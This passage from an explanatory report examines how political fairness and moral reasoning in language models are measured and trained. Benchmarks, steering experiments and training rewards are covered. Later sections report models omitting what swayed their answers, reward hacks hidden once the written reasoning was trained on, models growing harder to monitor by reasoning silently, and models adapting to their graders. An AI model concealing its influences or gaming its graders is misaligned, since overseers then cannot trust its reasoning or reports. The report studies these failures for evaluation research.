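Phan and colleagues tested several models on Anthropic's public Paired Prompts data and on two measures of their own. Sentiment Consistency compares the rhetoric and framing of two answers about matched political subjects, and Helpfulness Consistency measures how directly and substantively the answers help.

| Model | Even-handedness on Paired Prompts | Helpfulness Consistency | Sentiment Consistency |
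|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 78.8% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 71.5% | 25.2% |

The first three models score about 90% on one measure of political fairness and about 40% on another, partly because the measures test different things. Paired Prompts mainly measures whether two answers are similarly helpful, but two helpful answers can still differ in how they assign blame or where they place caveats. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-part critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam", offering instead to criticise particular doctrines, laws and movements. It attributed harm to Christianity as an institution, but in Islam's case to extremists or "patriarchal interpretations".

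The scoring also differs. A pair passes Anthropic's test if the grader finds the two answers similarly helpful overall. For Sentiment Consistency, the judge looks for 38 manipulation techniques and rates bias as none, slight or frequent. If slight bias earns half credit, a model with one small asymmetry in every pair scores only 50%. Anthropic anticipated this effect, noting that a test with more dimensions will find fewer models even-handed. Some of the shortfall in Sentiment Consistency may also be noise, since *Poli-Bias* found considerable differences between answers even after a trivial rewording.

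A third difference is that Anthropic mostly pairs opposing positions on one issue, whereas Phan and colleagues pair separate subjects, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, or the left-wing commentator Hasan Piker with the far-right Nick Fuentes. Their prompts include requests for evidence that each subject is good or bad. The facts about two people or two religions differ, so a fair model will sometimes describe them differently. To score 100%, a model would then have to ignore real differences, and it is unclear what score a perfectly fair reasoner would get.

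Results depend on the set-up, even on the same data. Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 on Paired Prompts, while Phan and colleagues reported 90%. A different grader or system prompt may explain the gap. Phan and colleagues also tested Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's public system prompt added. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, as many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful. The prompt made the model treat the two sides more alike, at least in part by making it more cautious with both.

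The rankings also change with the measure. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tied on Paired Prompts, but Claude scored higher on neutrality in the study by Wilde and colleagues. Grok 4.3 was closer to the political centre than either in the forced policy choices, but had the lowest scores for even-handedness and Sentiment Consistency. A developer who selected models by their closeness to the centre would choose Grok, even though it treated matched requests least evenly.

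## Judging the reasoning a model writes down

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this reasoning may be quicker than running swap tests, which need matched prompts and many answers, but it works only if a grader can recognise fair weighing in the text and the text reflects what actually produced the answer.

Most research on these two questions uses moral dilemmas, where, as with contested political questions, informed people can defend more than one conclusion. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations put too much emphasis on whether the verdict was accurate and too little on the quality of the reasoning.

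### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind an answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to reflect. A chatbot could write "the larger study deserves more weight" because it compared two studies of rent control, or because careful essays often contain such sentences. They call the difficulty of telling these two cases apart the facsimile problem.

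Haas and colleagues propose tests designed to expose an imitation. UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the university where their co-author Joshua May teaches, describes three:

- Unseen questions. Models have already read the standard moral tests and the commentary on them, so testers need new cases in which guessing what the examiner wants to hear will not work.
- Changes of wording and format. In one earlier study, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.
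- Relevant and irrelevant changes. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

The last test checks both conditions of fair reasoning. A model satisfies invariance if it ignores the day of the week, and responsiveness if it takes the party into account. As in a swap test, the tester has to compare answers.

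### Scoring reasoning against a checklist

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to grade the written reasoning itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. An LLM judge decides which criteria a text meets. The score is the share of the total weight that the text earns, and a text earns the weight of a fault by avoiding it.

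The experts sorted the criteria into five dimensions. The last column of the table gives the average results for the reasoning of 14 models on the 500 public cases.

| Dimension | What the criteria ask for | Share of criteria | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Naming the relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Setting out well-supported reasoning systematically | 13.1% | 53.6% |
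| Logical process | Explaining how the considerations interact | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarifying the possible actions and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how considerations bear on one another. Claude Opus 4.1 met 52.8% of the criteria for identifying considerations but only 32.3% of those for a helpful outcome. Chiu and colleagues read its reasoning and found that the model often analysed a dilemma in a detached way, then recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps.

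The criteria seem neutral between conclusions. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite choices in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance (p = 0.56). A grader can therefore use such a checklist on a contested question without first deciding which answer is right.

It is less clear that the scores measure reasoning ability. In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning implicitly, while smaller ones have to write out intermediate steps, giving the judge more to credit. The reasoning of commercial models was also usually available only as a summary generated by the provider.

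### Mentioning a consideration and weighing it

In *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (August 2026), Kierans, Dutt and colleagues objected that mentioning a consideration differs from using it. They argue that this kind of scoring may reward a model for listing considerations it never integrates, or penalise one that reasons without spelling everything out.

An invented checklist for rent control illustrates the problem. Suppose one study of 40 cities finds that caps reduced the supply of housing, and another study of three cities finds no effect. Two chatbots answer:

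- The lister names the interests of current tenants, the interests of people looking for a home, the size of each study and who paid for it. It then concludes, without explanation, that caps do not affect supply.
- The weigher says that the study of 40 cities deserves more weight than the study of three, so caps probably reduced supply.

| Criterion | Weight | Lister | Weigher |
|---|---|---|---|
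| Mentions current tenants | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mentions people looking for a home | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mentions the size of each study | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions who funded each study | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Explains which study deserves more weight | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 11 | | 8 (73%) | 5 (45%) |

The lister wins easily, although nothing it listed affected its conclusion. A developer could reverse the ranking by giving the last criterion a weight above 6. About a quarter of the criteria in *MoReBench* concern how considerations interact, which is a partial safeguard of this kind. But a model can also learn to settle on a conclusion first and then add a sentence about which study deserves more weight, so the developer would still need a swap test.

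### Whether the checklist was too strict

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. The experts had written checklists, while the models had written open-ended analyses, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points, weighted by importance. The same models' open-ended analyses had scored 68.2% to 71.9%.

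This is good evidence that the models know which considerations matter. It is weaker evidence that they weigh them well, because listing considerations doesn't require reaching a conclusion. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2% of the experts' points in its lists but scored only 54.4% for its analyses. In another comparison, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the experts' lists by more than two to one, and a longer list has more chances to match the experts' points.

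Zhu and Lazar then examined how the experts had worded their criteria. Some criteria combined several demands, and 44% were too specific to one line of argument, contrary to the benchmark's instructions. After two language models rewrote these in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, which suggests that the original criteria had penalised some reasonable analyses for arguing differently.

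However, more general criteria are also easier to meet. Under the rewritten criteria, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. Either small models analyse structured dilemmas almost as well as large ones, or the new criteria no longer separate good analyses from mediocre ones. Chiu and colleagues had experts write texts of low, medium and high quality to test the original criteria, and scoring those texts against the new criteria would help show which explanation is right. Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

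The comparison of expert and model checklists also bears on who should write them. Among the points that appeared on only one side's lists, 597 from the models and 103 from the experts were about balanced framing. A developer who used model-written checklists to reward answers might therefore put more emphasis on this surface marker. But 816 of the models' points and 102 of the experts' were about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, which is closer to weighing considerations.

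### Cross-examining the argument

A grader can also question a model about its reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues did this with nine models and 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. Their method comes from argumentation theory, in which each pattern of everyday argument has its own set of critical questions. For an argument from consequences, for example, one question is how likely those consequences are.

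The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reasons about the dilemma, reaches a verdict and justifies it to the reader.
2. An LLM judge identifies the pattern of argument and adapts its critical questions to the case.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two LLM judges score whether its claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion.

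The researchers applied this process separately to the reasoning and the justification, and both judges scored 3,389 defences. The models nearly always gave relevant answers, but the judges found a failure on at least one criterion in 18.2% of their 6,778 assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of the failures, mostly because they gave insufficient grounds.

Weakly grounded defences contained more hedges. Words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" made up 1.34% of the words in defences with low scores for grounds and 0.88% in the rest, or about ten hedges instead of seven in a defence of 750 words. Length does not explain the difference, since the median was 738 words for defences with low scores and 767 for those with high scores.

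Hedges are not necessarily a sign of bad reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues could not separate evasive hedges from warranted ones, and a model that qualifies a claim after a good objection is responding to that objection. The judges may also have marked some defences down for hedging, as LLM judges did in experiments by Lee and colleagues. The count of hedging words is rough, because "may" can express permission and "could" can express ability.

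Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for these dilemmas, their results refute the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, which predicts that an imitation will fail under questions about its individual steps. This shows that the models can do more than produce a plausible first paragraph. But successfully defending a conclusion doesn't show how the model reached it, since a barrister can also answer hard questions about a case they were paid to argue.

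Comparing the models' reasoning with their justifications gives some reason to doubt that the justifications reflect the reasoning. In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model's justification used a different pattern of argument from its reasoning. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so a reader who saw only the justifications would overestimate how often the models had decided by consequences. The reasoning also held up slightly better under questioning than the justifications in all eight models for which the researchers could score it, but the models had the advantage of seeing both texts when they defended the reasoning.

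### Faithfulness

Checklists and cross-examination assess what a text argues. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. A chatbot might oppose rent control because the person asking is a landlord, then justify its answer with housing studies without mentioning the landlord. That reasoning could be accurate and well argued but still unfaithful.

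To measure faithfulness, researchers add a cue to the prompt, find the cases where it changes the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions the cue. Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman published an early demonstration in 2023. In one test, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions but gave other reasons. Henselmans and colleagues cite this work as evidence that written reasoning can rationalise a bias without revealing it.

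Turpin and colleagues prompted ordinary models to explain their answers step by step. Later reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, do not reliably mention such influences either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to prompts. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

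At such rates, a chain of thought that mentions no influence from the user's identity is only slightly reassuring. Suppose the user's identity sways 30% of a chatbot's answers, and the chain of thought mentions this in a quarter of those cases. No influence is mentioned in the other 92.5% of all answers, which consist of the 70% that were not swayed and the 22.5% that were. The absence of a mention therefore lowers the probability that an answer was swayed only from 30% to 22.5 / 92.5, or about 24%, whereas a mention would raise it by much more.

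Written reasoning should be more revealing when a model cannot solve a problem without it, because some of the computation then has to happen in the text. By late 2026, models needed written reasoning for fewer problems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let overseers follow what a model is doing are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, gives figures from the institute's study. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most.

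Mathematics is an imperfect guide to judgment, but a person needs much less than 40 minutes to notice that one study covers 40 cities and another covers three. A current model could probably compare the two studies, or favour the one that helps the user, without writing anything down.

OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after pretraining can also reason better without written steps. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call the ability to reason without written steps and the ability to control written reasoning imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

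Outsiders often cannot read a model's original reasoning. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, so Henselmans and colleagues could score only the model's justifications. For Claude and Gemini, they had to use summaries of the reasoning, which may misrepresent it.

### Looking inside the model

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, so some researchers examine the model's internal activity. A language model processes a prompt in stages called layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers study these numbers mainly with probes and steering experiments.

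A probe is a small program that predicts some property of a prompt from the numbers a model computes while reading it. To build one for rent control, researchers would record these numbers for several hundred studies, label each study by the side it helps, train the probe on most of the studies and test it on the rest. Cheon's classifiers for detecting a user's doubt about climate change were probes of this kind. If a probe predicts well, the numbers contain the information, but the model may not use it. A model that understands a study's findings will almost inevitably represent which side they help, so this probe would probably succeed even if the model were perfectly fair.

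In a steering experiment, researchers change a model's internal activations while it is working and see whether its answer changes. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used this method on mortgage decisions. They gave Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, 1,500 pairs of invented applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans.

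The decisions were fair by this measure. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It treated the two names differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10.

Internally, the two versions diverged. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the numbers for each group of names and subtracted one average from the other. The size of the difference grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They next added a multiple of this difference, μ, to the numbers for individual applications:

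h(steered) = h + d × α × μ

Here h is the original list of numbers, d is +1 to push towards the Black-associated average or −1 to push towards the White-associated one, and α sets the strength of the push. The researchers tried values of α up to 40.

Researchers took 32 applications with White-associated names that the model had approved and pushed its internal representations of them towards the average for applications with Black-associated names. In the middle layers, the strongest push turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushing rejected applications with Black-associated names the other way was much less effective at producing approvals. The model had this uneven sensitivity even though its decisions were fair, so comparing approval rates could not have revealed it.

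The experiment shows that information about names can affect decisions when researchers amplify it, but not that it affected the original decisions, which were almost identical for the two groups. A strength of 1 corresponds to the average difference that changing the name makes to the model's representation, and the matched applications showed that this difference hardly alters approvals. The average difference was about 1% of the size of the full representation, so a strength of 40 changes the representation by roughly 40%, far more than any name would.

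A change this large might also push the model towards denial for reasons unrelated to race, since the model already denied nearly three-quarters of applications. To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But those differences were also much smaller, so the same value of α gave a weaker push. A comparison with pushes of equal size would be more convincing.

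Results from other models are also mixed. Qwen2.5 14B made equally fair decisions, but steering most affected its decisions about applicants with Black-associated names. Llama 3.1 8B also treated the two groups alike, but steering made its output incoherent before it reliably changed any decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann add that a model may have legitimate uses for information about a person's background, so the presence of that information alone does not make the model unfair.

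## Training methods that reward consistent treatment

Swap tests measure how consistently a model answers matched prompts, and developers can also train a model for that consistency. Phan and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, did this for political topics with Political Consistency Training (PCT).

Bias can be defined as inconsistency rather than strong opinion. By this definition, someone who says "I hate cats" isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. The definition corresponds to invariance but includes nothing like responsiveness.

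### Matched topics and 38 techniques

To measure inconsistency, Phan and colleagues paired 50 topics associated with the left with 50 associated with the right, such as labour unions with the Chamber of Commerce, and John Maynard Keynes with Milton Friedman. They put each pair into five request templates, each with four versions asking how good, bad, right or wrong the topic is, which gave 1,000 pairs of prompts.

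For the Sentiment Consistency score, a judge reads both answers in a pair and looks for 38 techniques in seven categories:

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Citing only the studies that support one narrative |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Burying a point in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | Hedging inconvenient facts and stating convenient ones flatly |
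| Agency and causality | 7 | Blaming one side's failures on its character and the other's on circumstances |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | Presenting a consensus view and a fringe view as equally valid |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answering a criticism by pointing to a similar fault in the opponent |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding stronger proof from one side |

Several of these techniques use superficial signs of fairness to hide unfair reasoning, for example by hedging selectively or invoking "complexity" only against unwelcome conclusions. A judge with this list can therefore treat hedging as a fault when the model does it for only one side.

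The Helpfulness Consistency score is the average of a judge's separate ratings of each answer, so it measures helpfulness more than consistency. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both.

### The training reward

The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model selected about 500 with a clear left–right dimension, and the researchers turned these into two sets of 500 prompts.

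One set of prompts asks the model to argue for a position, as in "Tell me how good [a position] is". A helpfulness judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the training converts the score into a reward between −4 and 2. Refusals and empty both-sides answers receive −2, and answers without specific evidence receive at most −0.5. An answer receives the full 2 points only if it takes a position, supports it with specific evidence and addresses strong counterarguments in a measured tone.

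The other set asks open questions, as in "Tell me about [a topic]". For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote two anchor answers. Its instructions were to act as a secret left-wing or right-wing activist who appears neutral and makes no incorrect claims. A sentiment judge then gives the trained model's answer two scores:

- Bias runs from 1, as left-wing as the left anchor, to 5, as right-wing as the right anchor. A score of 3 earns 4 points, 2 or 4 earns 2 points, and 1 or 5 earns 1 point.
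- Substance runs from 0 to 2. A description that never evaluates the topic scores 0 and earns nothing. An answer that ends with a remark such as "the debate continues" scores 1 and earns 1 point. A real conclusion scores 2 and earns 3 points.

The reward for an open question is the product of the two:

reward = bias points × substance points

The table compares this with a reward that adds them.

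| Answer | Bias points | Substance points | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no evaluation | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Balanced, empty conclusion | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Somewhat slanted, real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Balanced, real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

A balanced answer that evaluates nothing would still earn 4 of the 7 possible points if the scores were added, but it earns nothing when they are multiplied. Multiplication also gives a model a stronger incentive to take a position, because replacing an empty conclusion with a real one adds 8 points instead of 2.

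During training, neither judge compares answers about two matched topics. Phan and colleagues rely on using the same scale for topics from both sides. This rewards consistency only indirectly, and judging one answer at a time cannot show whether the model held another topic to a different standard.

### Uniform caution and uncritical compliance

Phan and colleagues argue that training on either score alone would teach the model a shortcut. A model rewarded only for even sentiment could hedge, refuse or present both sides on every topic, while one rewarded only for helpfulness could adopt whatever slant the prompt invites. The first resembles the imagined model in the rent-control example that never decides, and the second resembles the one that agrees with whoever is asking.

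An existing model can rank high on one of the two scores and low on the other. Claude 3 Opus had the highest Sentiment Consistency of any released model in the study, 48.6%, but the lowest Helpfulness Consistency, 24.4%. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 31.1% on Sentiment Consistency and 82.9% on Helpfulness Consistency. These figures are not evidence that training on one score would produce either pattern.

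A prompt can also improve one score at the expense of the other. Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness made Claude Opus 4.7 more consistent in sentiment but less helpful, and the average of its two scores hardly changed (51.8% before and 51.6% after). Helpfulness fell partly because the instructions tell the model to end a persuasive piece with opposing perspectives, while the helpfulness judge marks down answers that discuss them at length.

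### Results

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge during training and GPT-5.5 to grade the consistency tests afterwards. They also used Anthropic's Paired Prompts, which compares how a model helps with requests from opposing sides.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Best recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
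| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Even-handedness on Paired Prompts | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

A small model overtook much larger ones after training on about 1,000 prompts. The gain in helpfulness also limits how unequal its help can be. With an average of 95.1%, the two sides' scores can differ by at most 9.8 points, whereas an average of 51.6% would allow a gap of almost 97 points. The share of its Paired Prompts answers with substantial hedging or counterarguments rose slightly, from 39% to 43%, so the model did not become more helpful by dropping caveats.

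Sentiment Consistency improved less. Of the five kinds of request, the trained model scored lowest on requests for evidence, at 52.2%. Fair weighing matters most for these requests, although the evidence about two subjects can legitimately differ.

The trained model also had the highest scores when three other models acted as judge, with a Sentiment Consistency between 45.2% and 59.8%. The order of the other models varied more with the judge. GPT-5.5 ranked third of six on Sentiment Consistency when it judged itself and last when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge. The improvement from training is therefore better established than small differences between the other models.

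### Transfer to the value of lives

PCT also changed judgments that the training prompts did not ask for. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between outcomes for different numbers of people from different groups. They used these choices to estimate exchange rates, which express how many people in one group the model valued as much as a fixed number in a reference group. A rate of 1 means the model valued people in both groups equally.

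The average distance from equality is reported on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into a typical factor. A factor of 38 means that, when comparing two groups, the model typically valued one 38 times as much as the other.

| Groups compared | Factor before training | Factor after training |
|---|---|---|
| Racial groups, with white people | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientations, with moderates | 28 | 4.8 |
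| Religions, with atheists | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures, with the model itself | 35 | 15 |

Before training, the model valued the lives of every non-white group below those of white people. Training reduced the inequality considerably but did not remove it.

This is evidence that rewarding how a model treats political topics can change more than its wording. It is weaker evidence about fair reasoning, because valuing lives equally is a moral norm that a model can follow without weighing any evidence. A model that has learned to treat groups alike could still dismiss studies that hurt one side's case.

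### Whether the reward tracks fair reasoning

The PCT judges still read only text. The helpfulness judge's instructions call for specific statistics, dates or court cases, but do not require it to check whether they are correct. A model could therefore earn the same reward for an invented figure as for a real one, unless the judge happened to detect the invention. Grading with a different model after training protects against faults specific to one judge, but not against faults that both judges share.

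Using a midpoint is also a problem because the best-supported answer may not be halfway between two activists' answers. Suppose the evidence is 4 to 1 that rent control reduces supply, and the model concludes that it probably does. If the judge considers that conclusion somewhat right-wing, the answer gets 2 × 3 = 6 points, while an answer that called the evidence evenly split would get 4 × 3 = 12. If the evidence were 4 to 1 the other way, the fair answer could lose half its reward for being somewhat left-wing.

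Phan and colleagues reply that the method targets only the contested gap between left-leaning and right-leaning framings, and leaves consensus positions in place. This is a good reply about vaccines and autism, because neither anchor may contain incorrect claims, so neither the anchors nor their midpoint should include the claim that vaccines cause autism. But the reply does not cover questions like rent control in this example, where the evidence favours one side without settling the matter.

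A careful judge could reduce the problem by scoring balance on how an answer is framed. The judge's instructions allow a balanced answer to reach a definite verdict, so the judge might give full marks to an evenly worded answer that rates the claim 80% likely to be true. The reward would then depend on how well the judge can tell a justified conclusion from a slanted one.

The anchors can also be asymmetric, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any asymmetry. They tested four models for writing the anchors. Only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's pairs differed enough to be usable, and in 1.9% of cases it refused to write the right-leaning answer or slanted it to the left. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97.6% of pairs were usable. Anchors could pass the test if they differed and leaned the intended way, even if one was further from the evidence than the other. Phan and colleagues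 suggest that anchors written and labelled by people could be better.

PCT also moved Qwen3-14B's preferences in forced choices between US policies closer to the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on the researchers' left–right axis. Phan and colleagues caution that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate before recommending a policy. That target is more defensible for questions of value, but an assembly's opinion is not evidence about a policy's effects.

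Perfect Sentiment Consistency is also a doubtful target because the facts about matched topics may differ. For instance, the evidence for the health effects of veganism and the carnivore diet may not be equally good.

Prompts that ask for a case create a related problem. If someone asks how good a policy is and the model replies that the evidence is against it, the judge can count this as arguing in the wrong direction and score it −2. A well-documented case for the policy scores at least 1. This is reasonable for training a model to help people prepare for debates, but it discourages the model from telling a user that a premise is mistaken.

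Phan and colleagues also note that their topics come from US and Western politics, and that testing single exchanges misses bias that develops over a long conversation. They trained only one model. Their results support a claim about more equal treatment, but none of their measures tests whether the model's conclusion changes when the evidence is reversed.

### Training with a description of the grader

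PCT is meant to improve the grader. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead keep a flawed grader and give each training example a label that describes the grader and its flaws. When the model is in use, they replace this with a label that describes a better grader than any used in training. They hope the model will associate the flaws in its training data with the original labels and stop reproducing those flaws when the label changes.

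To test this, the researchers generated deliberately biased political texts from four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the texts without labels, one with the correct label for each text, and one with the labels in random order. They then tested the models on Anthropic's 1,350 Paired Prompts, using the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training.

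| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with random labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Original model, no biased training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The correct labels added 15 points, and the random labels show that extra text in the prompt was not the cause. But training on biased data without labels had lowered the model's score by about 32 points, so the labels prevented slightly less than half of that loss. A developer who could leave out the biased data would do better. Harris and colleagues respond that comparing the result with the original model doesn't answer their question, which is what to do when the training data are biased. They treat the result as an indication of the effect's direction, because Claude models both wrote the training texts and graded the answers.

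A second experiment rewarded a model for agreeing with users about one-digit addition. The training varied how much reward the model earned for accepting a wrong answer, and the labels stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When told that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, the model trained with correct labels wrongly agreed on 21.6% of the problems, compared with 47.9% for the model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to use the label in only six of them.

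The method might help a developer whose raters reward a calm tone without checking the studies. The developer could label the ratings as coming from people who didn't check the studies, then ask the trained model to answer as if an expert would check every claim. This works only if the model already knows how to weigh the studies, as it presumably knows one-digit addition.

It also teaches the model to adapt to its grader, a risk that Højmark and colleagues measured in OpenAI's o3. If the model lost the label or inferred that its real grader was careless, it might return to the behaviour that a careless grader rewards. Harris and colleagues warn that developers could misuse the method to optimise a model under weak oversight while hidden failures remain.

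### Training against irrelevant cues

Bias-augmented consistency training, an older method that Chua and colleagues described in 2024, rewards a model for giving the same answer and needs no judge of fairness. The developer records the model's answer to a plain question, then adds an irrelevant cue to the prompt, such as the user's guess at the answer, and trains the model to give its original answer anyway. Nobody has to know the correct answer, because the training target is the model's own response to the plain question.

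Chua and colleagues found that training against one kind of cue also reduced the influence of other kinds, though not as much. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers applied the method to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared it with a version that trains the model's internal activity to stay the same when a cue appears. Both reduced sycophancy, but the original method made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply.

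In the rent-control example, this training could correct the model that agrees with whoever is asking. Without information about the user, that model weighs the studies correctly and answers 80% or 20%, depending on their findings, so training it to give landlords and tenants the same answers would make it fair. The training would not change the model that favors landlords, because its answers of 80% and 50% are already the same for every user.

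To correct that model, a developer would have to reward consistency across mirrored evidence. Rewarding equal movements in log-odds would not be enough, because a model that stayed at 50% whatever the evidence would also earn the reward. The developer could instead invent studies of known strength, such as a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, and reward the model for moving its log-odds by 1.39 (the natural log of 4) in the right direction each time. This would reward the model for responding to evidence as well as for treating both sides alike, although it might learn to do so only with invented studies that state their strength clearly.

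### Rewarding the written reasoning

A developer might also want to reward fair reasoning in a model's chain of thought, but Google's experience with a different kind of misconduct, reward hacking, is a warning against this. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning, after which the reasoning mentioned a smaller share of the model's reward hacks.

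Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the report. During the run:

- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was behaving better. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as signs of them in the solutions did, it took 126 at the end and left about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many as at the start.

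In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and it concerns shortcuts rather than contested questions.

Rewarding fair-sounding reasoning could teach a model to hide what influences its answers. Suppose a judge penalises a chatbot whenever its reasoning mentions that the user is a landlord. The chatbot can avoid the penalty by ignoring that fact or by using it without mentioning it, and the judge cannot tell which it did.

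Such a reward would also make the reasoning less useful for detecting bias. Suppose the user's identity sways 30% of answers, and the chatbot mentions this influence only when it exists. If the chatbot omits the influence from its reasoning in 11.2% of the swayed cases, an answer whose reasoning does not mention it has about a 5% chance of being swayed. If the omission rate rises to 36.4%, that chance rises to about 13%. Developers who reward consistent answers without scoring the reasoning avoid directly training the chatbot to hide the influence, and can still check the reasoning for signs of bias.

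### Teaching models the reasons for principles

OpenAI is exploring an approach that depends less on rewarding particular features of a text. On 29 October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI is also looking at training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter.

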